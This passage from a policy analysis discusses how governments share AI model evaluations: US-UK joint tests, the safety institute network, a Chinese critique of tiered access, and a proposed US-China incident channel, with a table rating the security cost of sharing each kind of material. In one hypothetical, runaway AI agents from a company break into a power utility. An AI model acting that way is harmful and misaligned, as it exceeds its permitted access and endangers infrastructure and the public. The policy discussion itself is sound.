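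The simplest form of sharing is a joint test. The American and British institutes tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024 and OpenAI's o1 the following month, and published both results. They still have a memorandum of understanding, and their work on Kimi K3 suggests that the partnership has continued despite the changes in Washington. Two teams can catch each other's setup mistakes and split expensive tests, but both depend on the same few companies for access.

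American reports on American models have largely stopped, so British reports have become more important to everyone else, including Americans. An official at a small water utility in Ohio who wants a government's view of what GPT-6.2 Astra can do to a network has to read UK AISI's report. It is fortunate that such reports are available, but a British government could also decide to classify the results.

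Nine countries and the European Union launched a wider group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco in November 2024. Its joint exercises have concentrated on methods, for example by running the same tests of agents in several languages. Without common methods, countries can't compare their results. The network has no power to demand access to models, and China was not a founding member.

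The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio and colleagues led, comes closest to a shared assessment. Its advisory panel is international, so a government can cite it without relying on a rival's intelligence service. It reviews published evidence and does not test models or judge which groups plan to attack. It is useful for agreeing on what kinds of danger exist, but a yearly report is too slow for deciding what to do about a model released last week.

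NSPM-11 tells the Director of National Intelligence to prioritize collecting and analyzing intelligence on threatening foreign AI, and the Secretary of State to plan how to share the findings with allies. Allies would learn things that no public test could establish, such as whether a foreign government was using a certain model for espionage, but they would have to take most of these findings on trust.

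### The view from China

The Fudan University paper, from a research center in Shanghai, treats this sharing as suspect. It predicts that American assessments will become a basis for labeling foreign technology as risky and rallying allies against it. It also describes a tiered system in which the government sees a new model first, then its trusted partners, and then everyone else. Countries and companies outside the circle may find it harder to get models, computing power and evaluation methods, and AI could spread through rival blocs.

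Lutnick's boast about CAISI's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek gives the first claim some support. NIST (2026) said in a March presentation that one of CAISI's areas of focus was shaping the international environment to support adoption of American AI. A Chinese reader could reasonably wonder whether such an office would publish a finding favoring a Chinese model, although CAISI's later findings on DeepSeek's costs show that it sometimes does.

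The claim about tiers describes them accurately but leaves out the main argument for them, which is that every country benefits when the makers of widely used software get a model before attackers do. The Fudan paper's complaint is stronger where the government chooses partners for their loyalty, and nobody can rule that out without published criteria. The paper also contains little about China's own secrecy.

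Its most useful point is that, in a crisis, armed forces that use AI may misread an accident as a deliberate move, and governments have no mature channel for explaining such incidents to one another. The same problem arises with cyber attacks, as the early confusion over the Hugging Face break-in showed.

### What rivals can safely share

The United States and China took a step toward such a channel in September 2026. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reports an arrangement for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which Beijing calls the China-U.S. AI Dialogue.

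*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to decide what such talks should cover. It considers whether working together would advance dangerous capabilities, expose sensitive information or give a rival an opportunity to do harm, and finds that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable areas. The table applies the same concerns to sharing assessments, and its ratings are rough judgments.

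| What a government shares | What the other side gains | Security cost with a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an incident | Time to respond, less risk of misreading it | Low, though embarrassing |
| Testing protocols | Results that both can compare | Low |
| Verification tools | A way to check promises | Low to moderate, depending on the access they need |
| Scores of unreleased models | Early warning | Moderate, since they show what is worth stealing |
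| Test tasks with working attacks | The ability to repeat the test | High |
| Models without safeguards | The most complete test | Very high |

The harm from sharing depends on the danger being assessed as well as on what is shared. A protocol for scoring whether a model refuses to help with a nerve agent gives away little, but one that explains how to get the best hacking performance out of a model would help a rival's hackers, even if it contained no attack.

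Verification is attractive because it reduces the need for trust. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want the United States to speed up work on technologies that would let parties that distrust each other make agreements and verify compliance. They are mainly concerned about AI that automates AI research, and they also want to extend the American lead over China. They present the lead as leverage in negotiations, but Beijing may see an attempt to lock in an advantage and be less willing to talk.

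An incident channel is easier to set up and could be useful sooner. Suppose a Chinese company's runaway agents broke into an American power utility, and several days passed before anyone knew whose they were. US officials might spend those days planning a response to an attack that nobody had ordered. A call from the Chinese government could prevent that, provided the company had told the government what happened and US officials believed the explanation.

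The main difficulty is getting the other government to believe the caller, because a government caught spying could also call it an accident. The channel would work best if the caller could supply evidence, such as logs of what the agents did, but these can expose the company's methods. Over time, each side could also check whether the other's warnings had been accurate. Neither government has much reason to report its own espionage, so the channel is more likely to help with runaway tests and criminals whom both sides want to stop.
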